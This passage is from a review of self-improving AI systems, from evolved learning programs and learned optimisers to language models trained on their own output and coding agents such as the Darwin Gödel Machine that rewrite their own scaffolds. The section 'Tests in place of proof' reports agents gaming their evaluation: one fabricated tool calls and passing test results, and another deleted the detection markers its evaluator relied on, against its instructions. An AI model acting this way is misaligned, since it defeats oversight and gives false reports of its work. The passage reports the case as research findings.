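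Each candidate was a program with three parts. "Setup" filled the memory, "Predict" gave an answer for one example, and "Learn" changed the memory after seeing the correct answer. The search usually began with empty programs. At each step it picked ten random programs from the population, copied the most accurate one, usually made a random change to the copy, and deleted the oldest program. A change could add or remove an instruction, alter one detail of an instruction, or replace every instruction in one of the three parts.

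Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10 million did better than the standard method. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random search, and on harder problems random search found no good programs.

Evolution still rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. Backpropagation solves the credit-assignment problem by working backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Real and colleagues had made this discovery easier by supplying only the operations that a two-layer network needs and by generating the data with such networks. When programs were scored on a single task, evolution produced programs with the right weights already written in. Programs that learned the weights evolved only when the same program had to do well on many tasks, such as 100.

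In the main experiment, the search had nearly the full list of operations and ran on 10,000 processes. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as two of the CIFAR-10 classes. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a simple two-layer network on pairs of classes not used in the search. The best program got 84.06% right on the final test, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network, and it also did better on three other sets of pictures. The comparison was fair by Li and Talwalkar's standards, because the researchers used as much computing to tune the two-layer network as to find and tune the evolved program. But a two-layer network was a weak baseline in 2020, and the search could not produce programs with the sliding filters that good image networks use.

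The approach resembles Friedberg's in 1957, since both made random changes to short programs. Friedberg's machine did worse than chance, and Real and colleagues did far better than chance, for several likely reasons:

- They selected whole programs and did not try to give credit to single instructions.
- Accuracy over thousands of examples can register a small improvement, while Friedberg's simplest tasks had an answer of one binary digit.
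- One instruction could process a whole table of numbers, so useful programs were short.
- Each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

They also ran into the problem Minsky had pointed out in Friedberg's work, that most small changes to a program have no effect. Their system ran each new program on 20 examples and compared its predictions with those of earlier programs. If the predictions matched an earlier program's, the system reused that program's score, which made the search four times as fast.

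An evolved program might calculate a setting from an expression that happened to give a good value only on the search tasks. After the search, the researchers had to find such lines and replace them by hand. They cited Lenat's and Schmidhuber's self-improving programs as forerunners but wrote that they had "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement". The evolved algorithms learned to classify pictures, but they were not used to evolve new algorithms.

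In 2023, Google researchers ran a similar search that started from a standard training rule instead of an empty program. They found Lion, a simpler rule that people could use on large networks. Ren and colleagues argue that searching through low-level code or raw weights had long held self-improving systems back, and that language models helped by narrowing the search to plausible changes. AlphaEvolve, for example, uses a language model to propose edits.

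### Networks that train networks

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. In the simplest one, each step is

new weights = old weights − α × g

where g, the gradient, gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Adam, a popular optimiser from 2014, also keeps running averages of past gradients. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network, U, that has adjustable weights θ of its own:

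new weights = old weights − U(g; θ)

One way to train the optimiser U is to make slightly altered copies of its parameters θ, use each copy to train a network from start to finish, and shift θ towards the copies that produced the smallest errors. Each small change to the optimiser therefore requires several complete training runs, which take a great deal of computation.

A learned optimiser is a neural network that trains other neural networks, so it could in principle train its own successor. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), by Luke Metz and others at Google, reports that a learned optimiser trained new ones about as well as Adam did for the first 10,000 steps, after which the new optimisers got worse.

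Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, then removed Adam from the training entirely. They started with ten learned optimisers whose weights were random and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, together with the optimiser that was training it. At first, most of the optimisers learned slowly or not at all. After several days they became useful, and progress sped up because they were also training one another. They eventually outperformed Adam, even when its step size was tuned separately for each task.

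This is the clearest case of recursion in the period, because a better optimiser was also a better tool for making the next one. The tasks, the optimisers' structure and the selection rule stayed fixed. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, equivalent to nearly 14,000 years on a single core. The tasks on which the learned optimiser beat Adam were the ones used in training. The paper does not include a swap test between an early and a late optimiser. The steepening curve suggests that the late one would do better, but it does not show by how much.

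Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built VeLO, a much larger learned optimiser for general use. Training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or about 4,000 TPU-months in total. VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 small test tasks, and less than a quarter as many on about half of them. The test tasks resembled the ones it had trained on.

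VeLO did worse as the tasks became less familiar:

- It fell behind on networks with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion, it was unstable and lost to a standard optimiser that nobody had tuned.
- It became unreliable beyond about 200,000 training steps.
- In one experiment it had to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the robot only learned to stand still.

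VeLO also must be given the number of training steps in advance. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation, noted this limitation and did not find VeLO faster than competing optimisers.

The VeLO team also tried using VeLO to train a new optimiser of the same design. The error fell at first, but training became unstable after about 500 steps. VeLO could train an older and simpler type of learned optimiser, which suggests that VeLO's complicated structure was part of the problem. The team concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach".

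### Self-play, with the rules as referee

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had a much better evaluator than any of these systems. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, gave it the rules and no human games. Its network looked at a position and produced a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of who would win, v. Before moving, the program searched through 1,600 continuations, which gave it better probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules determined the result, z, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduced

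(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a term that discouraged large weights. For example, if the network gave a move a probability of 30% and the search raised it to 75%, training moved the network's own figure towards 75%. The next search then began from better suggestions. Unlike Samuel's program, which adjusted its weights to match its own later scores, AlphaGo Zero also learned from the correct result of every game.

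A newly trained network replaced the current one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. An equally good network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program. People had written the search, the training rule and the test for whether a new network should replace the old one, and none of these changed during training.

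Within a few years, DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, then built MuZero, which searched using learned predictions of its moves' effects instead of the rules. The results MuZero learned from still came from real games. Even in Go, where the rules reliably determine who won, self-play did not guarantee a player without weaknesses, because it covers only the positions that the program happens to reach. By early 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a very strong program trained in a similar way.

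Most tasks have no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine who wins. No rule determines which of two essays is better, and a person who judged one pair a minute, without sleeping, would need more than nine years to judge 4.9 million pairs. A second network could learn to imitate that person's judgments, but the first would then learn to produce whatever the second scored highly, including essays it scored highly by mistake. In medicine, a single trial can take years, and nobody can simulate a patient as exactly as a Go board. Mathematics and programming are more like Go, because a computer can check a formal proof or run tests on a program, although a faulty program can still pass its tests.

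## Language models trained on their own output, 2022–2026

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determined who had won. From 2022 on, researchers used a similar loop to train language models. The model writes many answers to a set of questions, an evaluator picks the good ones, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. Of the 1,250 papers surveyed by Chen and colleagues, 340 are about such loops.

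### The gap between generating and judging

The only new information in this loop comes from the evaluator. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the evaluator accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The training set then contains 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 75% of it is right. If the evaluator accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share of right answers would stay at 60%, however many answers the model wrote.

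Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap:

gap = J(answers that survive the filter) − J(all answers)

J is the average score, so the gap in the example is 15 points. Training never copies the surviving answers perfectly. If it loses at most ε points in doing so, then

J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

A model can therefore learn from its own judgments if it accepts its right answers more often than its wrong ones and the resulting gap is larger than what training loses. It doesn't have to be better at judging than at answering. With the same acceptance rates, a model that gets 90 of 100 answers right would still have a gap of about 5 points.

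Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models write 128 answers to each question and then judge them. On school mathematics, most medium-sized and large models had a positive gap, while the smallest had almost none. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for a model with 72 billion weights that answered 41% of them correctly. They attribute this to models being unable to check facts they have not learned.

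They also tested models on small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. A model with 7 billion weights still gained nothing from judging its own solutions, presumably because it could not check them reliably. A model with 72 billion weights solved 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the solutions it accepted were right.

The trivia result may depend on how often a model has seen a fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models and tested them throughout training. The models could tell a true statement from a false one before they could supply the answer, and the gap between the two abilities usually shrank with more training. The models were mainly judging statements supplied by the researchers, not their own answers, so this does not directly contradict the earlier result. When the researchers later changed a fact,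 the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

A poor judge can waste much of the benefit of writing many answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) has a simple formula for this, which applies when someone picks the answer with the judge's highest score out of N:

expected gain = ρ × (expected gain with a perfect judge)

The gain from having a judge pick the best of several answers depends on the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. If the quality of ten answers follows a bell curve, a perfect judge's pick is on average about 1.54 standard deviations better than a single answer. With a correlation of 0.5, the average gain is only 0.77 standard deviations. Training can also lower the correlation, because the model learns to produce what the judge overrates. True quality can then decline while the judge's scores keep rising.

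### STaR and the answer key

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, avoided that problem by using questions with known answers. They wanted GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, to reason step by step, but had only a few examples of written reasoning. Each round of their procedure has four steps:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples and writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question.
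2. The program keeps the reasoning if the answer matches the answer key.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the right answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The program removes this hint before training.
4. The program trains the original GPT-J on all the reasoning it has kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Addition showed the clearest gain per round. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, the model correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps.

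On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J reached 72.5% with STaR and 60.0% when trained directly on the answers. GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large, reached 73.0% with direct training. On school mathematics, STaR reached only 10.7% after more than 40 rounds, compared with 5.8% for direct training.

These are large gains over direct training, but STaR also used more computing because the model wrote out its reasoning for thousands of questions in every round. Without the hints, the model stops improving once it solves no new training questions, since it learns only from those it gets right. The hints helped with addition and everyday questions but made little difference in school mathematics.

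Checking answers against a key also lets through poor reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so random guessing succeeds a fifth of the time, and the program keeps the reasoning that came before each correct guess. In STaR, only the collection of written reasoning improved from round to round, while the questions, the answer key, the original weights and the training algorithm stayed fixed.

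### Models that score their own answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check a response against, so Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model judge its own answers. They started with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers, the latter selected because they agreed with human rankings.

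In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new request and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. The program paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades. It then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-graded answer more likely relative to the lower-graded one.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | School mathematics |
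|---|---|---|---|
| After training on human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one round of self-training | 15.4% | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The model got better at both answering requests and judging answers. A better judge should pick better training examples for the next round, so this is a plausible case of recursion. But the judge improved by only 3 points through self-training, compared with nearly 14 points from the human-ranked grading examples. Yuan and colleagues also did not test the effect of swapping the earlier and later judges.

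The win rates may also be inflated because GPT-4 picked the winners, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. The average answer became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds. The researchers also compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences followed the same trend. That makes it less likely that length explains all of the improvement, but they checked only 50 requests.

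The grading instructions and the training algorithm, DPO, stayed fixed. A separate model wrote new requests, and another company's model, Claude 2, helped choose when to stop each round of training. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) extended the method by having the model judge each step of its mathematical reasoning.

### Why the gains stop

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics with models of 7 to 72 billion weights, each judging its own answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and did not take noticeably longer to do so in larger models. The smaller models improved in the first round partly by learning to put the answer in the required format.

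The example with 100 answers shows how the gap can disappear. After one round, the model has mostly stopped making the mistakes its judge can catch. If the judge accepts the remaining wrong answers as often as it accepts right ones, another round of filtering has no effect. STaR could continue for dozens of rounds partly because its answer key did not have this problem, and partly because its early rounds were very short.

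The models' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Over several rounds of training, pass@k rose when k was small but fell when k was large. The models had become more consistent, but they had lost some rare correct answers.

### Model collapse

Loss of variety is much worse when nothing filters the generated text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Later models got worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits of different colours.

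Rare material disappears first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and each generation trains on a sample of 1,000 words from the previous one. The chance that the word is missing from the first sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that learns only from that sample will never use the word, so no later generation can recover it. Unusual facts and styles disappear the same way, and each model's errors add to the loss.

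Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers would not normally throw away their real data. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last. If developers instead add the generated data to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times its value after the first generation. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had also found that keeping 10% of the original data left only minor degradation.

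The reply seems right about the worst form of collapse, but a bound on the error means only that the models stop getting worse. To improve them, the loop still needs an evaluator. STaR had both safeguards, since it checked every answer against human data and returned to the original weights in each round.

### Models that write their own lessons and problems

In 2025 researchers gave models more control over their own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* introduced SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A program trains the model on this text, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The program then trains the model to write more self-edits like those that led to the best scores.

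Training on the passage alone led to 33.5% correct answers, and SEAL's notes raised this to 47.0%. Notes the same model wrote before it had practised writing self-edits reached 39.7%, so a little under half of the gain came from restating the passage. SEAL's notes also slightly outperformed those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This is useful evidence of a better improver, because practice on some passages made the model better at writing training material for others.

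However, the result comes from only two rounds, and the model tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In SEAL, it consists only of training data and, in some tasks, settings such as training step size. The rule that turns these into new weights stays fixed.

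Absolute Zero, also from 2025, has a model set its own problems. For example, the model writes a short program and an input, then tries to predict the output. A computer runs the program to find the right answer. The model earns more reward for setting harder problems, but none for problems it always or never solves. Training a 7-billion-weight coding model this way raised its average score on mathematics and programming benchmarks by about 10 points, although none of the training problems came from people. The "zero" refers only to this stage, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

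R-Zero uses two copies of a model, one to set mathematics problems and one to solve them. The problem-setter is rewarded most when the solver gives its most common answer about half the time. The problems have no known answers, so the solver trains on its own most common answers. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-weight model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. But as the problems got harder, the share of these training answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. The training answers were therefore becoming less reliable while the model was still improving, so it is doubtful that many more rounds would have helped.

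Both systems kept the training algorithm and the reward formula fixed, and Absolute Zero also used a fixed programming language to check answers. Chen and colleagues describe a study which found that such self-play collapses by default unless researchers control what enters the training set and tie the reward to something real. Even a sound evaluator does not always prevent collapse. In another study they cite, a model's programming scores rose and then collapsed, sometimes nearly to zero, although its reward came from an automatic check.

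### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Systems such as Absolute Zero use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether this teaches models anything new by giving problems with checkable answers to models from before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts, often hundreds, the original models caught up and usually solved more.

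If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model has a 92% chance of solving the harder problem at least once, while the trained model has none.

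Later studies reached conflicting results. Fang Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash* that this kind of training usually lost more correct solutions than it added. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in any number of attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that many of an original model's successes over hundreds of attempts are lucky guesses. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the original.

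On balance, short training seems mainly to make existing abilities more reliable, while long training on varied tasks can sometimes add new ones. Greater reliability helps anyone who needs a single answer, but it is a problem when a model is trained repeatedly on its own output, because the next round can select only from the answers the model still produces.

### Agents that run the training

Until this point, people had written the training recipe. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents change the recipe for a 30-billion-weight NVIDIA Nemotron model. The task was to solve logic puzzles from a public competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents started with the same model and the same human-written training code. One ran the code unchanged to measure random variation, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. Another agent then read the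 results and rewrote the instructions for the next round.

| Round | Internal test score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87. In round 3, the agents found ways to do well on the internal test that hardly helped in the competition. Their next instructions were to look for changes that would raise the competition score even if the internal score fell. Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But the system was only making good use of the fixed rules they had given the agents, which were to treat the competition score as authoritative and to watch how far the two scores diverged.

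Shi and colleagues also call the competition score held-out, but the system read it after every round and used it to choose what to try next. Some of the last gains may therefore be luck, especially as each was only one point and they ran the campaign once. They later ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, without a human result for comparison.

The evaluation and the supervising agent's rules stayed fixed. Every round started from the same model weights, so only the instructions accumulated. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a later system that did better than rival agents at training four small models. Its version of the smallest model scored nearly as well on programming as the developers' own version.

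### Whether repeated training makes the next round easier

Companies often retrain the same model repeatedly, each time on new examples of preferred behaviour. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, use the term "scientific amnesia" for a process that keeps updating a model without getting better at doing so. For example, the process might have to search again for settings that had already worked on similar data.

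Researchers at Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on three sets of programming problems in sequence, starting each run from the previous run's weights. They compared five ways of choosing the training settings, including random choice, a fixed schedule, and reuse of the best settings from similar earlier runs. The score was lower on the third set than on the first with every method except the fixed schedule, where it was higher.

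This is weak evidence of amnesia. The first set of problems was labelled easy and the third medium, so scores might have fallen even if the process had learned something. Three of the four declines were one-sixteenth, apparently the smallest possible change in score. The scores also came from batches used during training rather than from held-out tasks.

When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to three runs per method, the fixed schedule no longer improved. Reusing earlier settings now did best, ending with an average score of 0.83, against 0.75 for random choice. This would be expected if the records of earlier runs were useful, but with only three runs of one method and two of the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

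## Agents that rewrite their own code, 2023–2026

An agent's scaffold is mostly code and written instructions, which a language model can read and edit like any other software. From 2023 on, researchers built agents that rewrite their own scaffolds while the model's weights stay fixed. This is a more literal kind of self-modification than retraining, and it is cheaper and easier to undo.

### Edits that usually make sense

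A language model has learned from a great deal of code, so its edits resemble those programmers make, such as adding a missing check, unlike Friedberg's random changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes models in this role as "intelligent mutation operators". Joel Lehman and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 by planting bugs in a short program. As the number of bugs rose, the chance of fixing them all in one edit fell much more slowly for a language model than for random mutation.

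Agents' edits to their own code still fail often. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known system of this kind, only 51.3% of the new versions could still edit code. However, a search can work even if it has to discard about half its candidates.

In 2023 Eric Zelikman, who had led the work on STaR, and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), a program that improves its own source code. The first version was a short program that took another program and a scoring function, prompted a language model for several better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. They then ran this improver on its own code, scoring each new version by how well the programs it produced did on a set of small tasks. With GPT-4, later versions did better, and some used search methods that the first one lacked, such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell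 from round to round. The method therefore worked only when the language model was already good enough at improving code.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, went from a short improver to a complete coding agent. They started with a deliberately simple one. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, which could only overwrite a whole file. The system keeps every working agent in an archive and produces one new agent in each of 80 rounds:

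1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the main benchmark, the top agents attempt 200 in all.

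The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its offspring that can edit code. An agent that solved half the tasks and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solved 30% and has no offspring gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Old versions always have some chance of being picked, so the search can return to them when newer ones don't lead to improvements.

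An agent can change its tools, instructions and control code, but the language models, diagnosis step, archive, selection rule and tests stay fixed.

### What the system gained

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from Python software projects. The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best later agent solved 50.0%. Polyglot has exercises in six programming languages. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini for this benchmark, and the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could view part of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They could also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

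Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

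When the first agent made every edit, so that the improver never changed, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 when the improver could change too. The 11-point difference is the evidence that agents also got better at improving agents. This evidence is indirect, because the old and new improvers did not start from the same program.

A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. All the versions made the same number of edits, but more of the full system's agents got past the first ten tasks, so the extra money probably went on testing. For $22,000, the version without self-improvement could have made about twice as many edits. That might not have helped much, because its progress had already slowed, but nobody tried it.

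The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench would have looked smaller if it had started with a better scaffold. In late 2024, Anthropic had reported 49% on the full benchmark for the same model with a simple hand-written scaffold, whose editing tool could already replace specific text. The Darwin Gödel Machine had to develop a similar tool itself. It automated a useful piece of engineering, and its final result was about the same as what human engineers had already achieved.

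Polyglot is a better test of whether the gains carry over to new tasks. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of all 225, so selection had inflated its score somewhat. If its results on those 50 stayed the same, it solved about 29% of the other 175, which had played no part in choosing it. That is still about double the first agent's 14%.

The improvements found on SWE-bench also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. The best agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although its improvements were found only on SWE-bench.

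The agent that had evolved on Polyglot barely helped other models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three tasks out of 225 in each case. Most of the agent's improvements probably made up for difficulties that o3-mini had with the first scaffold and the Claude models did not, though Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the improvements generalise.

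### Tests in place of proof

The original Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was better than continuing to search for another. The Darwin Gödel Machine requires neither a proof nor a higher score. It adds any agent that can still edit code to an archive, and the agent's score affects only how often it becomes the parent of new agents. The system can therefore adopt changes whose value nobody could prove, such as a new editing tool. It can also reach better versions through worse ones, as it did twice in producing its best SWE-bench agent.

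Without a proof, there is no guarantee about tasks outside the benchmark or about later edits. The system relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at editing itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which Schmidhuber helped develop, instead favours agents whose descendants score well, because its developers found that an agent's own score was a poor predictor of how well its descendants would do. The success-story algorithm of the 1990s similarly evaluated a change by everything that followed.

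Agents can also raise a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they used the system on a different problem. In long sessions, Claude sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and passing test results without running anything. The scaffold added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the model copied these markers into its text, the evaluator counted an imaginary call.

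One agent scored 1.67 out of 2, partly through genuine attempts to detect and remove imaginary tool calls. Another got a perfect score by deleting the code that added the markers the evaluator used to detect those calls, although its instructions were to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the evaluator could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw more of this behaviour when they did not hide it. EURISKO's self-crediting rule had similarly altered the records behind its score.

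### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a diagnosis step that people had written specifically for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this step. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. In the main experiments, the language models, tasks, tests and rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

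In coding, the system did about as well as the earlier one, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The differences were larger on two other tasks, which it worked on together for 100 rounds: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71 for the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robot. With a frozen meta agent, the medians were 0 and 0.21.

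The starting score of 0 for paper review is misleading, because a coin toss would get about half the decisions right. The first agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. When people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to these two jobs by hand, it scored 0.59 and 0.35, not significantly worse than the hyperagents.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a direct test of recursion. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs and gave them a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to improve a task agent and could not change itself in that time. The gains are medians over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

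| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Gain in test score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) |
| Original | From earlier runs | 0.10 (0.00–0.56) |
| From earlier runs | Original | 0.62 (0.55–0.66) |
| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 0.63 (0.54–0.63) |

Comparing the two meta agents that started from the original task agent is a swap test, and the later one clearly won. It had learned habits useful for almost any job, such as recording every version's score and keeping notes on what had worked. In one note, it recorded that a recent version was accepting 94% of papers, attributed this to an earlier over-correction, and set out stricter rules for the next version.

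However, the test is less demanding than it appears from the scores. The original task agent again scored 0 because of its format, so an improver that could get past this problem had a large advantage. When a hyperagent instead started from a good grader that people had designed, it raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

The later meta agent had also needed 100 earlier rounds. In another experiment, the whole system ran for 200 rounds on the grading job and could keep changing its meta agent. It reached 0.64 when it started from the earlier hyperagents and 0.61 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier runs gave it a head start, but most of that advantage disappears when their rounds are counted too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

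### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the clearest case of such methods in practical use. It improves programs other than itself. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models propose edits based on earlier versions and their scores. The system runs and scores each new version and stores the promising ones as examples for later rounds.

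Google reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve had been running in its data centres for over a year and recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had helped to produce its own successor. The effect is small, saving one day in a 100-day training run. Google's researchers called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months. A shorter training run also does not by itself make the next Gemini better at finding faster routines.

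These are the company's own figures, and outsiders cannot check them. But the scheduling rule's long use in production is strong evidence that it works, because a bad rule would waste expensive machines.

AlphaEvolve needs an objective that a computer can measure. A computer can time a routine, check its output against the correct output, or test a scheduling rule on records of past workloads, and then reject thousands of bad edits without anyone reading them. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's evaluation of its own work. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked evaluators. Nobody has a comparable way to score whether a research question is worth asking.

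### Agents that edit training code

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small version of the same idea. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text it was not trained on. Every edit gets the same training time, so the agent cannot improve the result simply by using more computing time.

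Karpathy reported that in two days his agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training code and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a larger model, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That 11% saving is impressive for code he had already tuned by hand. However, the small model did not replace the model that ran the agent, so the agent did not get better at finding further changes.

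Jiang (2026) got much less from a similar process in *DARWIN*. GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then old model, edited nanoGPT, an earlier training program by Karpathy, over five generations. The abstract reports a 1.26% improvement in how efficiently training used the hardware, but the results section reports the same change as a decline, from 0.397 to 0.392. Perplexity, for which lower is better, fell from 38.50 to 37.70 in the fourth generation, but the best model of the last generation scored 38.57. Of the 48 training runs, 18 failed. Jiang concludes that there was no significant improvement.

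The contrast resembles the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in STOP. But Jiang's models trained for only 100 steps each, so the small scale of the experiment may also explain the weak result.

### A customer-service system in daily use

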